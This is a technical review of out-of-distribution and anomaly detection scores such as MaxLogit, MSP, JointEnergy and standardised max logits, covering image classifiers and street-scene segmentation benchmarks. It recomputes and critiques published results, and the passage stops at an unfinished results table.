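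KL matching's lead on ImageNet comes mostly from one test set of computer-generated blobs, where it scored 99% and MaxLogit 79%. Without the blobs, MaxLogit would be ahead by about two points on average. On the three sets of real photographs, KL matching averaged 81% and MaxLogit 82%, both ahead of MSP at 78%. The close overall averages of KL matching and MaxLogit therefore depend partly on which test sets were included.

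This makes the look-alike explanation more credible but doesn't rule out other causes. KL matching and MaxLogit could do equally well on average while correcting different mistakes. A more direct test would take ID images with low MSP, split them by whether their top classes are look-alikes, and check whether MaxLogit's improvement comes from the look-alike group.

The success of KL matching doesn't show that feature length is irrelevant either. KL matching never uses the logits, but the full list of softmax probabilities determines them up to a shared constant, which is known if the network's logits average to zero. One can then recover MaxLogit by taking the logarithm of the top probability and subtracting the average of all K log-probabilities. For the dog this gives 11.94 rather than 12 only because the dog's logits average 0.06 instead of zero. So in such a network softmax preserves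 almost all the information MaxLogit uses, and MSP loses it by keeping only one of the thousand probabilities.

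## How much did the maximum logit gain in the original experiments?

MaxLogit beat MSP on average in every setting that Hendrycks and colleagues tested, but the gain in AUROC ranged from about 3.5 points to almost 20. The first version of their paper, published in 2019, covered classifiers for 1,000 kinds of object and 365 kinds of scene. The 2022 conference version added classifiers for ImageNet-21K, a collection with about 22,000 classes, and a new set of OOD photographs to test them on. Both versions also covered multi-label classifiers, which can give one image several labels at once.

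### Objects and scenes

For ImageNet-1K and Places365, Hendrycks and colleagues used pretrained ResNet-50 networks and computed both scores from the same logits. Three of the OOD sets were synthetic: Gaussian noise, Rademacher noise (each pixel takes one of two extreme values at random) and computer-generated blobs. The others were photographs. They tested both classifiers on Textures, a set of close-ups of surfaces. They also tested the ImageNet-1K classifier on scenes from LSUN and Places365, and the Places365 classifier on Places69, which contains kinds of scene that Places365 lacks. The table gives the AUROCs they report for each set, with averages recomputed from the rows.

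| OOD images | ImageNet-1K, MSP | ImageNet-1K, MaxLogit | Places365, MSP | Places365, MaxLogit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 100% | 100% | 93% | 96% |
| Rademacher noise | 89% | 98% | 89% | 93% |
| Blobs | 80% | 79% | 72% | 98% |
| Textures | 80% | 87% | 65% | 79% |
| LSUN scenes | 75% | 77% | – | – |
| Places365 scenes | 79% | 83% | – | – |
| Places69 scenes | – | – | 61% | 64% |
| Average | 83.8% | 87.3% | 76.0% | 86.0% |

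For the object classifier, the largest gain came from Rademacher noise, which few deployed systems will encounter. On the three sets of photographs, the average rose from 78% to 82%, a real improvement that still left the detector far from usable as a safety device. With a threshold that caught 95% of the OOD photographs, MaxLogit also flagged an average of 59% of the ordinary ImageNet images, compared with 66% for MSP.

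The averages in the paper's main results need correcting. For ImageNet-1K, they are 84.6% for MSP and 87.2% for MaxLogit, supposedly over the same five OOD sets, but the full results list six. MSP's figure is its average without the blobs, while MaxLogit's matches, up to rounding, its average with them. The published gain of 2.6 points is therefore too small. The gain is 3.5 points over all six sets and 4.4 points without the blobs (84.6% to 89.0%). For FPR95, the same mismatch overstates MaxLogit's improvement. The published averages fall 8.4 points, from 44.2% to 35.8%, but over all six sets the drop is only 5.5 points, from 41.2% to 35.7%.

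This looks like a mistake in compiling the table. In the first version of the paper, Hendrycks and colleagues left the blobs out of the main ImageNet results and printed some of the blobs' figures in the row for Rademacher noise. The appendix also has a small error in MSP's average AUROC, which it gives as 85.2%, a figure that matches neither selection of test sets. None of this changes which detector performs best.

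The scene classifier's average gain was much larger, at 10 points, but four fifths of it came from two of the five test sets. MaxLogit gained 26 points on the blobs and 14 on Textures. Without the blobs, the average gain is 6 points, and without either set it is 3.3. Places69 is the most demanding of the five because a scene classifier has to notice that a scene is of a new kind. MaxLogit raised the AUROC there by only 3 points, to 64%, and made FPR95 slightly worse, from 88% to 89%.

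On CIFAR-10, by contrast, MSP averaged 90.08% and MaxLogit 90.22%. This fits the look-alike explanation, but CIFAR-10 and ImageNet also differ in image size, network and OOD sets, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the class list. Vaze and colleagues gained 3.5 points with only six CIFAR-10 classes, which suggests that the training procedure matters too.

The original ImageNet-1K and Places365 results come from a single architecture, which is another reason not to give much weight to a difference of a few points, since the best method can change with the network. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (2025) compares FPR95 for MSP, MaxLogit and energy on three networks. MSP was best on a variant of ResNet-50, energy on MobileNetV3 and MaxLogit on a Swin Transformer. MaxLogit never came last, which is a decent argument for using it as a default.

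### Species, a test for 22,000 classes

A classifier trained on ImageNet-21K is hard to test on OOD detection because its training classes already cover most of what the usual OOD datasets contain. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore built Species, a collection of photographs of organisms that they selected to fall outside the ImageNet-21K classes. They took the images from iNaturalist, a website where people post observations of wildlife. An automatic quality check removed the poorest images, and paid workers then flagged others that were low in quality or irrelevant. Species has 714,379 images of 1,316 species in ten groups, which range in size from 163,049 images of fungi to 1,462 of microorganisms. Some of these images may still not be new to an ImageNet-21K classifier.

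They also proposed a second use for Species, in which researchers train a classifier to recognise some of the species and treat the rest as OOD. That would be closer to the problem an ecologist faces. The published results all concern the first use, with the validation images of a cleaned version of ImageNet-21K as the ID data.

The original experiments used three networks: TResNet, a Vision Transformer (ViT) and an MLP-Mixer. TResNet is a relative of ResNet. A ViT splits an image into patches and processes each one using information from all the others, while an MLP-Mixer combines patches in a simpler way. The table shows their AUROCs.

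| Group | MSP, TResNet | MSP, ViT | MSP, Mixer | MaxLogit, TResNet | MaxLogit, ViT | MaxLogit, Mixer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amphibians | 40.1% | 41.3% | 42.7% | 48.3% | 49.0% | 50.1% |
| Arachnids | 45.6% | 44.8% | 47.1% | 54.6% | 55.0% | 57.2% |
| Fish | 40.6% | 41.2% | 41.8% | 55.5% | 53.6% | 53.4% |
| Insects | 46.8% | 47.6% | 47.8% | 54.9% | 52.8% | 52.1% |
| Mammals | 45.0% | 47.6% | 48.1% | 50.0% | 47.5% | 46.3% |
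| Mollusks | 44.5% | 43.4% | 44.8% | 51.9% | 49.8% | 51.6% |
| Fungi | 66.0% | 63.9% | 63.7% | 76.8% | 76.1% | 76.4% |
| Plants | 68.4% | 65.7% | 67.2% | 75.8% | 72.9% | 73.9% |
| Protozoa | 72.9% | 71.8% | 71.2% | 81.6% | 81.8% | 79.1% |
| Microorganisms | 76.3% | 69.3% | 72.7% | 82.4% | 81.0% | 84.9% |
| Mean | 54.6% | 53.7% | 54.7% | 63.2% | 61.9% | 62.5% |

MaxLogit gained about 8 points on every network, more than it gained on ImageNet-1K. But the resulting averages combine two very different results. With TResNet, MaxLogit averaged 79% on fungi, plants, protozoa and microorganisms, but 52.5% on the six animal groups, which is barely better than chance.

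MSP was below 50% for all six animal groups on all three networks, so a random photograph of an unfamiliar animal was more likely than not to get higher confidence than a random ID image. The look-alike argument plausibly explains this. Many ImageNet-21K classes overlap or are hard to tell apart, which lowers the confidence on ID images, while a clear photograph of one animal may strongly resemble a single known class. The experiment doesn't test this explanation, though, and a difference in photographic style between the two sources could have the same effect.

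Hendrycks and colleagues say that MaxLogit beats MSP on all the OOD test sets with all three ImageNet-21K networks, but their tables show a few exceptions. On mammals, MaxLogit was 0.1 points behind with the ViT and 1.8 points behind with the Mixer. On ImageNet-1K, it was a point behind on the blobs, where its FPR95 was also worse, at 32% against 26%. These exceptions are small and the pattern is otherwise consistent, but the mammals result matters more than its size suggests. ImageNet-21K has many mammal classes, so this set tests near-OOD detection, which neither score could do.

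### The dispute over pretrained transformers

Species was partly a reply to *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* by Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021). They had taken a ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21K, fine-tuned it on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 and used CIFAR-10 as the OOD data. This is a near-OOD test because both datasets consist of tiny pictures of everyday things, such as animals and vehicles. The best earlier AUROC was about 85%, and their best model reached 96%. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data and CIFAR-100 as the OOD data, it reached 98.5%. They also tried this second task by hand, sorting 3,780 images, and scored about 96%.

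Their best results used the Mahalanobis distance instead of a logit score. This detector computes the average feature vector of each training class and measures how far a new image's features are from the nearest average. It gives more weight to differences in directions where the training features vary little. On the best model, Mahalanobis distance scored 96.2%, compared with 92.1% for MSP.

Hendrycks and colleagues objected that over 1,000 classes in ImageNet-21K overlap with CIFAR-10. The ViT had been pretrained on labelled cats and trucks, so the test didn't measure how it would respond to classes absent from its pretraining data. They made the same objection to *OODformer* (2021), which also used CIFAR as the ID data to test transformers pretrained on ImageNet. On Species, the ViT averaged 61.9% with MaxLogit and did no better than TResNet, and they concluded that scaling up transformers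 doesn't make OOD detection trivial.

Fort and colleagues called the opposing view "trivial" and claimed a significant improvement on near-OOD benchmarks. Their strongest claim was of "essentially closing the gap" to ideal performance on CIFAR. That claim included results from a detector trained on a few examples of the OOD classes, where one image per class was enough to raise the AUROC to 98.7%.

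The overlap is a serious problem for anyone who wants to know how a model handles truly new classes, but it can't alone explain why some models did better than others on CIFAR. Fort and colleagues also fine-tuned two ResNet-type models with the same kind of pretraining, so these had the same opportunity to learn about cats and trucks. They reached only 81.7% and 90.1% with the Mahalanobis distance, compared with 95.5% for a plain ViT and 95.3% for an MLP-Mixer.

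Another comparison gives a rough idea of how much the pretraining labels helped. A ViT pretrained without labels reached 88.8%. A ViT pretrained with labels, but stopped early so that its classification accuracy was about the same, reached 93.1%, around 4 points higher. The unlabelled pictures may still have included the supposedly unfamiliar objects, so overlap could have raised even the lower figure.

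The Species experiments removed most of the overlap, replaced 100 ID classes with thousands, skipped the fine-tuning and used only MSP and MaxLogit, leaving out the detector that had worked best for Fort and colleagues. Any of these changes could explain the low scores. Neither group ran the cleaner test of deleting the overlapping classes from the pretraining data, pretraining the same ViT again and repeating the CIFAR experiment.

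The two results are compatible. Broad pretraining seems to help a narrow classifier reject objects that the pretraining covered. This may be useful in practice, since a company that deploys a narrow classifier can choose a broadly pretrained one. Jouet, Duhart and colleagues (2023), in *Combining pre-trained Vision Transformers and CIDER for Out Of Domain Detection*, likewise reported that pretrained transformers were better detectors out of the box. On Species, which contains objects beyond the pretraining classes, the transformer had no visible advantage.

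### Classifiers that give several labels

A street photograph may show a dog, a car, a chair and a person. A multi-label classifier handles this by treating each label as a separate yes-or-no question. It turns each logit into its own probability with the sigmoid function:

$$p_k = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z_k}}$$

These probabilities don't have to add up to 1, so the classifier can give all four labels a probability of 98%. It can also give every label a low probability, which is sensible when the object is unfamiliar.

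Applying softmax to such logits discards this information. Suppose a classifier has 20 labels and gives the street photograph a logit of 4 for each of the four correct labels and −6 for the rest. It gives an OOD image a logit of −1 for one label and −6 for the others. The sigmoid probabilities are sensible, at about 98% for each of the four correct labels and at most 27% for any label on the OOD image. But MSP is 0.25 for the street photograph, because four labels share the total, and 0.89 for the OOD image, because −1 is well above −6. MaxLogit is 4 for the street photograph and −1 for the OOD image, so it ranks them correctly.

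MaxLogit is also better justified for multi-label classifiers than for softmax classifiers. The softmax loss doesn't determine the overall level of the logits, but the multi-label loss does, because under it a logit of 0 always means a probability of 50%.

Hendrycks and colleagues trained ResNet-101 networks on two multi-label datasets, PASCAL VOC (20 classes) and MS-COCO (80 classes). For OOD data, they chose 20 classes from ImageNet-21K by hand, including dolphins, leeches, croissants and bamboo. They excluded ImageNet-1K classes, on which the networks had been pretrained, to avoid the kind of overlap they criticised in the CIFAR tests.

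| Detector | PASCAL VOC | MS-COCO |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | 46.3% | 41.4% |
| Average logit | 47.9% | 55.5% |
| Dropout | 49.2% | 58.0% |
| Local outlier factor | 68.4% | 70.2% |
| MSP | 74.2% | 70.7% |
| MaxLogit | 90.9% | 90.3% |

The figures are AUROCs. Isolation forest and local outlier factor are general-purpose anomaly detectors, applied here to the penultimate-layer features. Isolation forest measures how quickly random splits separate an image from the others, and local outlier factor compares the density around an image with the density around its neighbours. The dropout detector switches off random parts of the network and measures how much the output varies.

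The gains over MSP, 16.7 and 19.6 points, are the largest in the whole-image experiments. They are also the least surprising, since MSP was never meant for this kind of classifier, and Hendrycks and colleagues called its use here naive. The obvious alternative is the classifier's highest sigmoid probability. Because the sigmoid function always rises with the logit, that score ranks all images exactly as MaxLogit does, so MaxLogit gains nothing over it. PASCAL VOC also has only 20 labels, so the result is weak evidence about long lists of similar classes.

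In *Can multi-label classification networks know what they don't know?* (2021), Wang, Bocchieri and colleagues repeated the test with their own ResNet-101 networks and got similar AUROCs for MaxLogit, 91.0% on PASCAL VOC and 90.9% on MS-COCO. Their FPR95 for PASCAL VOC, 36.3%, is close to the original 35.6% only by coincidence, because the two papers use opposite versions of the measure.

Wang and colleagues argued that the largest logit wastes information. If a photograph clearly shows a dog, a car and a person, each of the three is evidence that it is familiar, but MaxLogit uses only one. Their score, JointEnergy, adds up the evidence from all K labels:

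$$s_{\mathrm{JointEnergy}}(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \log\left(1 + e^{z_k}\right)$$

Each term is close to the logit when the logit is large, and close to zero when it is very negative. Absent labels therefore contribute almost nothing, which matters because most labels are absent from any given image. When Wang and colleagues added up the raw logits instead, the negative ones outweighed the rest, and AUROC on MS-COCO was 61.8%, compared with 89.1% for MaxLogit.

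In one of their examples, summing the scores over all labels corrects an error made by using the maximum. A familiar photograph of a dog, a car, a chair and a person had a highest single-label score of 1.63, below the 2.14 of an OOD image that the network misclassified as a bird. The sums were 3.23 for the familiar photograph and 2.19 for the OOD image, which is the right order.

| ID dataset | MaxLogit, DenseNet | JointEnergy, DenseNet | MaxLogit, ResNet-101 | JointEnergy, ResNet-101 |
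|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC | 89.2% | 91.1% | 91.0% | 92.3% |
| MS-COCO | 89.1% | 92.7% | 90.9% | 92.7% |
| NUS-WIDE | 83.6% | 88.3% | 83.1% | 88.1% |

Wang and colleagues found a gain in AUROC for every combination of network and dataset, including NUS-WIDE, a set of Flickr photographs with 81 labels. JointEnergy needs no tuning and takes almost no compute, so it is a better default than MaxLogit for multi-label classifiers. Part of the gain may come from the test design, because the ID photographs tend to show several labelled objects while the OOD images come from single-label classes. The sum would help less with an ID photograph that shows only one labelled object.

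Sun, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *EDGE*, found that JointEnergy also tends to reject images whose only labels have few training examples, because the network gives those labels low logits. To address this, they trained on auxiliary outliers and pushed the outliers' scores away from those of the lowest-scoring ID images. Aguilar, Raducanu and Radeva (2025), in *Multi-label out-of-distribution detection via evidential learning*, instead trained the network to output separate amounts of evidence for and against each label. One of their two families of scores sums over labels, following Wang and colleagues' argument for doing so.

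### Which rivals were missing?

In their abstract, Hendrycks and colleagues say that MaxLogit "outperforms prior methods" in all their large-scale tasks. For ImageNet-1K and Places365, the main comparison included only two prior methods, MSP and a detector by DeVries and Taylor, which adds a confidence output to the network. During training, lowering this output gives the network part of the correct answer but incurs a penalty, so the network should learn to output low confidence for inputs it would otherwise misclassify. This detector averaged 76.9% on ImageNet-1K and only 31.1% on Places365. The Places365 average is so far below chance that the detector must usually have given OOD images the higher confidence, so beating it there shows little about MaxLogit.

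The main comparison did not include ODIN, the detector that Liang, Li and Srikant proposed in 2017. ODIN divides the logits by a constant T, the temperature, before applying softmax, and slightly changes the image's pixels to widen the gap in confidence between ID and OOD images. Hendrycks and colleagues left it out because its users normally tune T and the size of the pixel change on the kind of anomaly that appears in the test. That is a fair objection to the usual tuning, but Wang and colleagues tuned ODIN without the test anomalies, using random noise, blends of two ID images, and ID images cut into shuffled patches.

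There is a closer connection between the two detectors than the original comparison suggests. When T is very large, the top softmax probability is approximately

$$\frac{1}{K}\left(1 + \frac{z_{\max} - \bar{z}}{T}\right)$$

where z̄ is the average logit. If the logits of every image average to about zero, as they do in many ordinarily trained networks, this ranks images as MaxLogit does. ODIN with a high temperature and no change to the pixels is then almost the same detector. In the multi-label tests, where Wang and colleagues replaced softmax with the sigmoid, the temperature can't affect the ranking at all. Their tuned ODIN had the same AUROC as MaxLogit in five of the six combinations of network and dataset, presumably because the tuning chose little or no change to the pixels.

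Hendrycks and colleagues reported one experiment that combined ODIN with MaxLogit. The combination raised the average AUROC from 87.2% to 88.8% on ImageNet-1K and from 85.8% to 86.5% on Places365. They gave no figures for ODIN alone, so the experiment shows that the two can work together but not which is better.

The results don't include the Mahalanobis distance because its calculation kept failing with numerical errors with 1,000 classes. The method requires inverting a matrix that describes how the features vary together, and when the features hardly vary in some directions, inversion magnifies tiny rounding errors. This is a practical drawback, but a standard remedy is to add a small constant to the matrix's diagonal, and the failure doesn't show how well the detector would have performed.

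In Wang and colleagues' multi-label tests, the Mahalanobis distance worked, but less consistently than MaxLogit. On MS-COCO, its AUROC was 88.6% with a DenseNet, close to MaxLogit's 89.1%, but only 49.5% with a ResNet-101, which is no better than chance. On NUS-WIDE, it scored slightly higher than MaxLogit with both networks.

Hendrycks and colleagues also tried adding a second training task, predicting how far an image has been rotated, which had helped on small images. On ImageNet, the AUROC with this task was 59.1% for MSP and 73.6% for MaxLogit, both lower than without it.

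The energy score is perhaps the most important omission from the 2022 version, since it had appeared two years earlier and needs only the logits. In later ImageNet-1K comparisons by Nguyen and colleagues and by Zhang and Xiang, energy and MaxLogit scored within a point of each other, so including energy might well have produced a tie. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025) calls MaxLogit a "strong baseline", which fits the original experiments better than the broader claim that it beat earlier detectors in general.

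## How are unfamiliar objects found within a street scene?

Every test so far gave each image a single score, which is too coarse for a street photograph where everything is familiar except a sofa lying on the road. Anomaly segmentation is the task of marking the pixels that belong to the unfamiliar object.

Detection starts with a semantic segmentation network, which assigns every pixel a class such as road, car or building. Most such networks in this research are trained on Cityscapes, a 19-class dataset of street scenes from European cities. The network outputs a logit for each class at each pixel and picks the class with the largest logit, so MSP and MaxLogit can be computed at each pixel without changes. Either one gives a map of the scene in which the pixels with the lowest values are the most likely to belong to something unfamiliar.

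Without such a map, the network gives the object one of its known labels. Blum, Sarlin and colleagues (2019), in *The Fishyscapes Benchmark*, show a strong network confidently labelling a tiger as a person. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Standardized Max Logits*, start with a network labelling a dog as road, which is more dangerous because a self-driving car might not brake.

### Where the test images come from

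Testing a detector requires street scenes with labelled objects that the network never trained on. Such scenes are rare, so researchers have pasted objects into photographs, placed real objects on real roads, simulated whole streets, and left ordinary classes out of training. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) and Basart's doctoral thesis, *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021), compare the main test sets. The table combines their counts with those from the test sets' creators.

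| Test set | Source of the anomalies | Test images | Kinds of anomaly | Anomalous pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fishyscapes Static | Pasted into photographs | 1,000 | 12 | about 2.5% |
| Lost and Found | Real objects on real roads | 1,203 | 9 | 0.12% |
| StreetHazards | 3D models in a simulator | 1,500 | 250 | – |
| BDD-Anomaly | Classes left out of training | 810 | 3 | 0.83% |

To build Fishyscapes Static, Blum and colleagues cut objects such as cows, sofas and aeroplanes out of PASCAL VOC images and pasted them into Cityscapes photographs at random sizes. They adjusted the objects to match the look of the photographs. They added artificial fog to some backgrounds so that a detector couldn't compare each picture with the public original.

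Lost and Found, from 2016, contains images of real hazards on German streets, filmed with the same camera setup as Cityscapes. It labels children and bicycles as anomalies, which is a problem because Cityscapes networks train on both. Blum and colleagues removed those sequences, labelled the rest of each scene, and published the result as Fishyscapes Lost & Found, with 100 public images and 275 hidden ones.

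Hendrycks and colleagues objected that a detector could score highly on pasted objects by finding signs of the pasting rather than the unfamiliar object. The light on pasted objects differs from the light in the rest of the scene, their orientation is often unnatural, and their outlines leave visible edges. Software for spotting manipulated photographs is good at finding such traces. Blum and colleagues knew of this risk and included the real images partly to expose it.

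Results on the hidden Fishyscapes images, measured by average precision (AP, a standard estimate of AUPR), suggest that the worry is justified. Jung and colleagues list a network that was trained on street scenes with pasted ImageNet objects and reached an AP of 96.8% on the pasted test objects but only 31.3% on the real ones. Their own detector, which never trained on pasted objects, reached 53.1% and 31.1%. The real obstacles are much smaller, so AP should fall for any detector, but size alone can hardly explain why the first network's 44-point lead disappeared.

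Blum and colleagues also ran a version of the test with new objects from the web, and improved the blending between March and June 2019. The AP of one detector, which estimates how common a pixel's features are in the training data, fell from 78.9% to 41.9%, while MSP's AP stayed at about 18%. The objects changed too, so blending may not be the only cause. Still, pasting seems to distort results for feature-based detectors more than for MSP.

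Hendrycks and colleagues avoided pasting by building StreetHazards in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. They placed 3D models in the simulated streets and re-rendered the scenes, so that lighting and weather affected the objects as they did everything else. The network learns 12 classes from three simulated towns and is tested in two others, with 250 models that include kangaroos, pirate ships and grandfather clocks. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the sizes and locations of these objects may be unrealistic. Chan and colleagues object more broadly that synthetic images, pasted or simulated, don't represent the situations that arise on real roads.

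BDD-Anomaly uses real photographs from BDD100K, a large driving dataset. Hendrycks and colleagues removed every image with a motorcycle, bicycle or train from the training and validation data and used these images as the test set. The objects were actually in the street, so a detector can't find them by picking up traces of pasting or rendering.

The unfamiliar objects are realistic but not varied. All three held-out classes are vehicles, and BDD100K has 10,229 bicycles and 4,296 motorcycles but only 180 trains. If the test images have a similar mix, trains hardly affect the score. Chan and colleagues also found labelling mistakes. The choice of classes to hold out is somewhat arbitrary. *Open-World Semantic Segmentation Including Class Similarity* (2024) reports results on a variant that treats bicycles as known, and scores on the two versions are not comparable.

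### MaxLogit on simulated and real streets

StreetHazards and BDD-Anomaly form the Combined Anomalous Object Segmentation (CAOS) benchmark. Hendrycks and colleagues tested six detectors on it. Five used a PSPNet, a segmentation network, with a ResNet-101 to process the image. One of these, the background detector, uses the probability of the catch-all "background" class. Another, the confidence branch, is the DeVries and Taylor method from the whole-image tests. The sixth detector was an autoencoder, a separate network that compresses and rebuilds the image, and its anomaly score is the rebuilding error at each pixel.

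| Detector | StreetHazards AUROC | StreetHazards AUPR | StreetHazards FPR95 | BDD-Anomaly AUROC | BDD-Anomaly AUPR | BDD-Anomaly FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 66.1% | 2.2% | 91.7% | 64.0% | 0.7% | 74.1% |
| Background | 58.6% | 4.5% | 69.0% | 69.7% | 1.1% | 40.1% |
| Confidence branch | 65.7% | 1.5% | 68.4% | 85.6% | 3.9% | 25.6% |
| Dropout | 69.9% | 7.5% | 79.4% | 90.8% | 4.3% | 16.6% |
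| MSP | 87.7% | 6.6% | 33.7% | 87.7% | 3.7% | 24.5% |
| MaxLogit | 89.3% | 10.6% | 26.5% | 92.6% | 5.4% | 14.0% |

MaxLogit performed best on every measure. Hendrycks and colleagues call the margin substantial, which is fair for AUPR and for the comparison with MSP on BDD-Anomaly. But its AUROC was only 1.6 points above MSP's on StreetHazards and 1.8 points above dropout's on BDD-Anomaly.

The AUPRs on BDD-Anomaly are much lower than the AUROCs, but a random score would have an AUPR of only about 0.83%, the average share of anomalous pixels. MaxLogit's 5.4% is about 6.5 times that, and MSP's 3.7% is about 4.5 times. The autoencoder's 0.7% is slightly below chance, so the paper's claim that all six methods clearly beat chance doesn't hold for AUPR.

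A low AUPR still means many false alarms. A BDD-Anomaly image has 921,600 pixels, of which about 7,600 are anomalous on average. At a threshold that catches 95% of those, MaxLogit also flags 14.0% of the ordinary pixels (its FPR95). That is about 128,000 pixels, or nearly 18 false alarms for every correct detection. MSP wrongly flags about 224,000 pixels.

To save memory, Hendrycks and colleagues computed each measure separately for every image and averaged the results. This makes the scores more lenient, because it in effect gives each image its own threshold. Suppose the anomalous pixels in a daylight scene have an anomaly score of 5 and the ordinary ones 3, while at night the scores are 9 and 7. The AUROC is 100% in each image. If both images have the same number of anomalous pixels and the same number of ordinary ones, pooling them lowers the AUROC to 75%, because the ordinary night pixels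 score higher than the anomalous daytime ones.

Chan and colleagues pool the images, applying each threshold to the whole dataset at once. This is closer to real use, because a car can't use the locations of the anomalies to choose a new threshold for each frame. Pooling gives large objects more weight, because they contribute more pixels. Pooled scores are not comparable with CAOS scores, even for the same detector.

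### False alarms at the edges of objects

Many of the false alarms lie along the borders between familiar things, such as where road meets pavement. A pixel there could belong to either class, so softmax splits the probability between them. Hendrycks and colleagues saw these outlines in the maps of both MSP and MaxLogit, but found them weaker with MaxLogit. They suggest that the logit for pavement rises as the logit for road falls, so the larger of the two may hardly change.

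Suppose that well inside the road, the logits are 10 for road and 2 for pavement, with all other classes far below. If both logits are 9 at the border, MSP drops from nearly 1 to 0.5, while MaxLogit only drops from 10 to 9. But if the road logit falls as fast as the pavement logit rises, they meet at 6. MSP is again 0.5, but MaxLogit also falls sharply. The explanation therefore works only if the second class's logit rises before the first one's has fallen very far. Hendrycks and colleagues offered it as a possibility and did not measure the logits along borders.

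This resembles the look-alike argument for long class lists, except that the two classes compete because they are next to each other in the image. StreetHazards has only 12 training classes, so a long class list can't explain why MaxLogit wins there. Basart reports that a score in the style of KL matching, which compares a prediction with the typical output for its class, beat the baseline in every task except segmentation. He speculates that a single pixel carries less information about its class. Borders could be another reason. Most pixels lie inside objects and dominate the average used as each class's typical output, so a pixel split evenly between road and pavement would match neither class.

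### Standardising the maximum logit

Jung and colleagues found a different weakness of MaxLogit in street scenes. The largest logit is typically much higher for some predicted classes than for others. An unfamiliar object that the network labels as road can therefore have a higher maximum logit than a train that it labels correctly. With one threshold for the whole image, the detector must then either miss the object or flag the train.

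Their remedy is to measure the maximum logit relative to what is normal for the predicted class. They run the network on its training images, group the pixels by predicted class c, and compute the mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c of the maximum logit in each group. The standardised max logit (SML) of a new pixel with predicted class c is

$$s_{\mathrm{SML}} = \frac{\max_k z_k - \mu_c}{\sigma_c}$$

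For example, suppose the maximum logit has a mean of 12 and a standard deviation of 2 for road pixels, and a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 1 for train pixels. An obstacle that the network labels as road has a maximum logit of 8, and a real train has 6.5, so MaxLogit wrongly ranks the obstacle as more familiar. SML standardises the scores to (8 − 12)/2 = −2 for the obstacle and (6.5 − 6)/1 = 0.5 for the train, and so ranks the train as more familiar.

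Two further steps rely on neighbouring pixels usually belonging to the same thing. The first corrects the scores near borders between predicted classes. It replaces the scores in a band around each border with the average of nearby pixels outside the band. It does this four times, with a narrower band each time, so that scores from inside each object spread towards the border. The second step smooths the whole map with a weighted average over a 7 × 7 grid of pixels spaced six apart. This average covers a region 37 pixels wide and can remove isolated false alarms.

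Jung and colleagues tested the full method on a DeepLabv3+ network with a ResNet-101. They used the public Fishyscapes images and Road Anomaly, a set of 60 web photographs of hazards such as animals and rocks. As in the CAOS tests, FPR95 is the share of ordinary pixels that the detector flags.

| Detector | Lost & Found AP | Lost & Found FPR95 | Static AP | Static FPR95 | Road Anomaly AP | Road Anomaly FPR95 |
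|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 6.0% | 45.6% | 14.2% | 34.1% | 20.6% | 68.4% |
| MaxLogit | 18.8% | 38.1% | 28.0% | 28.5% | 24.4% | 64.9% |
| SML, all steps | 36.6% | 14.5% | 48.7% | 16.8% | 25.8% | 49.7% |

MaxLogit beat MSP on all three sets, which supports the CAOS result with a different network and different anomalies. (The 2022 version of Hendrycks and colleagues' paper also includes the Lost & Found comparison, but appears to have swapped MaxLogit's AUPR and FPR95.) With a ResNet-50, however, MaxLogit had a better AP than MSP on Lost & Found but a worse FPR95, at 49.0% against 45.0%.

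Standardising alone reduced FPR95 on Lost & Found from 38.1% to 15.5%, almost the entire improvement. It also raised AP from 18.8% to 27.6%, about half of the total gain. The border correction and smoothing added the rest. Without standardisation, those two steps made plain MaxLogit slightly worse, because they average neighbouring pixels whose scores aren't comparable across classes. On Road Anomaly, the full method raised AP by only 1.4 points.

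Jung and colleagues also measured how well the network segments ordinary scenes when the detector is strict enough to catch 95% of the obstacle pixels in Lost & Found. They used mean intersection over union (mIoU), the overlap between the predicted and true areas of each class, averaged over classes. Without a detector, the network's mIoU on Cityscapes was 80.3%. It fell to 19.2% with MSP and 26.2% with MaxLogit, because those two detectors flagged so much of the familiar scene. With SML, it fell only to 68.7%.

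The standardisation adds about 1 millisecond to a running time of 61 milliseconds, and all the steps together add about 14 milliseconds. The main drawback, as Jung and colleagues point out, is that smoothing may erase obstacles no bigger than noise, which could include the distant hazards that a driver most needs to notice early.

### Counting objects instead of pixels

A detector can find nearly all the anomalous pixels in a dataset and still miss most of the objects, if a few large objects account for most of those pixels. This problem was one reason Chan and colleagues created SegmentMeIfYouCan, a benchmark published in 2021. Its images are all real, and its labels are private, so researchers submit their predictions for scoring.

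The benchmark has two parts. RoadAnomaly21 consists of 100 web photographs with 26 kinds of unfamiliar object, which can appear anywhere in the scene. RoadObstacle21 has 327 images, including snow and night scenes, with 31 kinds of object that are always on the road ahead. In RoadObstacle21, anything on the road counts as an obstacle, whether or not its class is familiar. This avoids disputes over whether, for example, a van is a new class or an odd car.

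To score objects, Chan and colleagues treat each connected patch of anomalous pixels as one item. For a true patch k, let K̂(k) be all the predicted patches that touch it, and A(k) the pixels of all other true patches. Their adjusted intersection over union is

$$\mathrm{sIoU}(k) = \frac{|k \cap \hat{K}(k)|}{|(k \cup \hat{K}(k)) \setminus A(k)|}$$

Suppose an object covers 100 pixels, and a predicted patch covers 80 of them plus 40 others. Ordinary intersection over union is 80/140, or 57%. If 30 of those 40 pixels belong to a second anomaly nearby, the adjusted version leaves those 30 out and gives 80/110, or 73%. The adjustment makes sense for driving, where marking every dangerous area matters more than separating two adjacent objects.

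An object counts as found if its sIoU is above a chosen level. A predicted patch counts as a false alarm if the share of its pixels that are truly anomalous is at or below the same level. That share is 110/120, or 92%, in the example. With TP objects found, FN missed and FP false alarms, the overall score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,\mathrm{TP}}{2\,\mathrm{TP} + \mathrm{FN} + \mathrm{FP}}$$

averaged over levels from 25% to 75%. The table shows some of the first results.

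| Detector | RoadAnomaly21 AUPR | RoadAnomaly21 object F1 | RoadObstacle21 AUPR | RoadObstacle21 object F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
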